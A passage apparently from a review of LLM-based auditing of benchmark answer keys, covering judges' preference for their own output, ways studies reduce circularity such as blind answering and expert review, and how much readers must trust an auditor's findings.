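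Models may also favour answers like their own. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tested 50 published claims on newer models and found that judges' preference for their own output had grown stronger. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), by contrast, compared three judges from two model families and found no preference for either family larger than one percentage point. Its judges could check each response against a solution that a community of puzzle solvers had verified. An auditor cannot rely on the stored answer in the same way, because it is checking whether that answer is correct.

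The studies reduce the circularity in different ways. In the medical audit, the auditor chose its answer without seeing those of the tested models, and the second reviewer had instructions to defend the key. This prevents the auditor from following the majority, but it doesn't remove mistakes that the models share. Zhai and colleagues treat agreement among models only as a reason to look again and leave the decision to experts. If Yue and Vance had automatically replaced all 63 wrong keys with the models' shared answer, two of the replacements would also have been wrong, and all 12 models would have received credit for them.

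Readers have to trust the auditor less for some findings than for others. Anyone who can read the code can confirm that a reference solution drops samples KL3 and WL3 and that the question doesn't mention dropping them. Confirming an objection to a chemical structure or a diagnosis takes a specialist, who needs to work out the answer before reading the model's argument.
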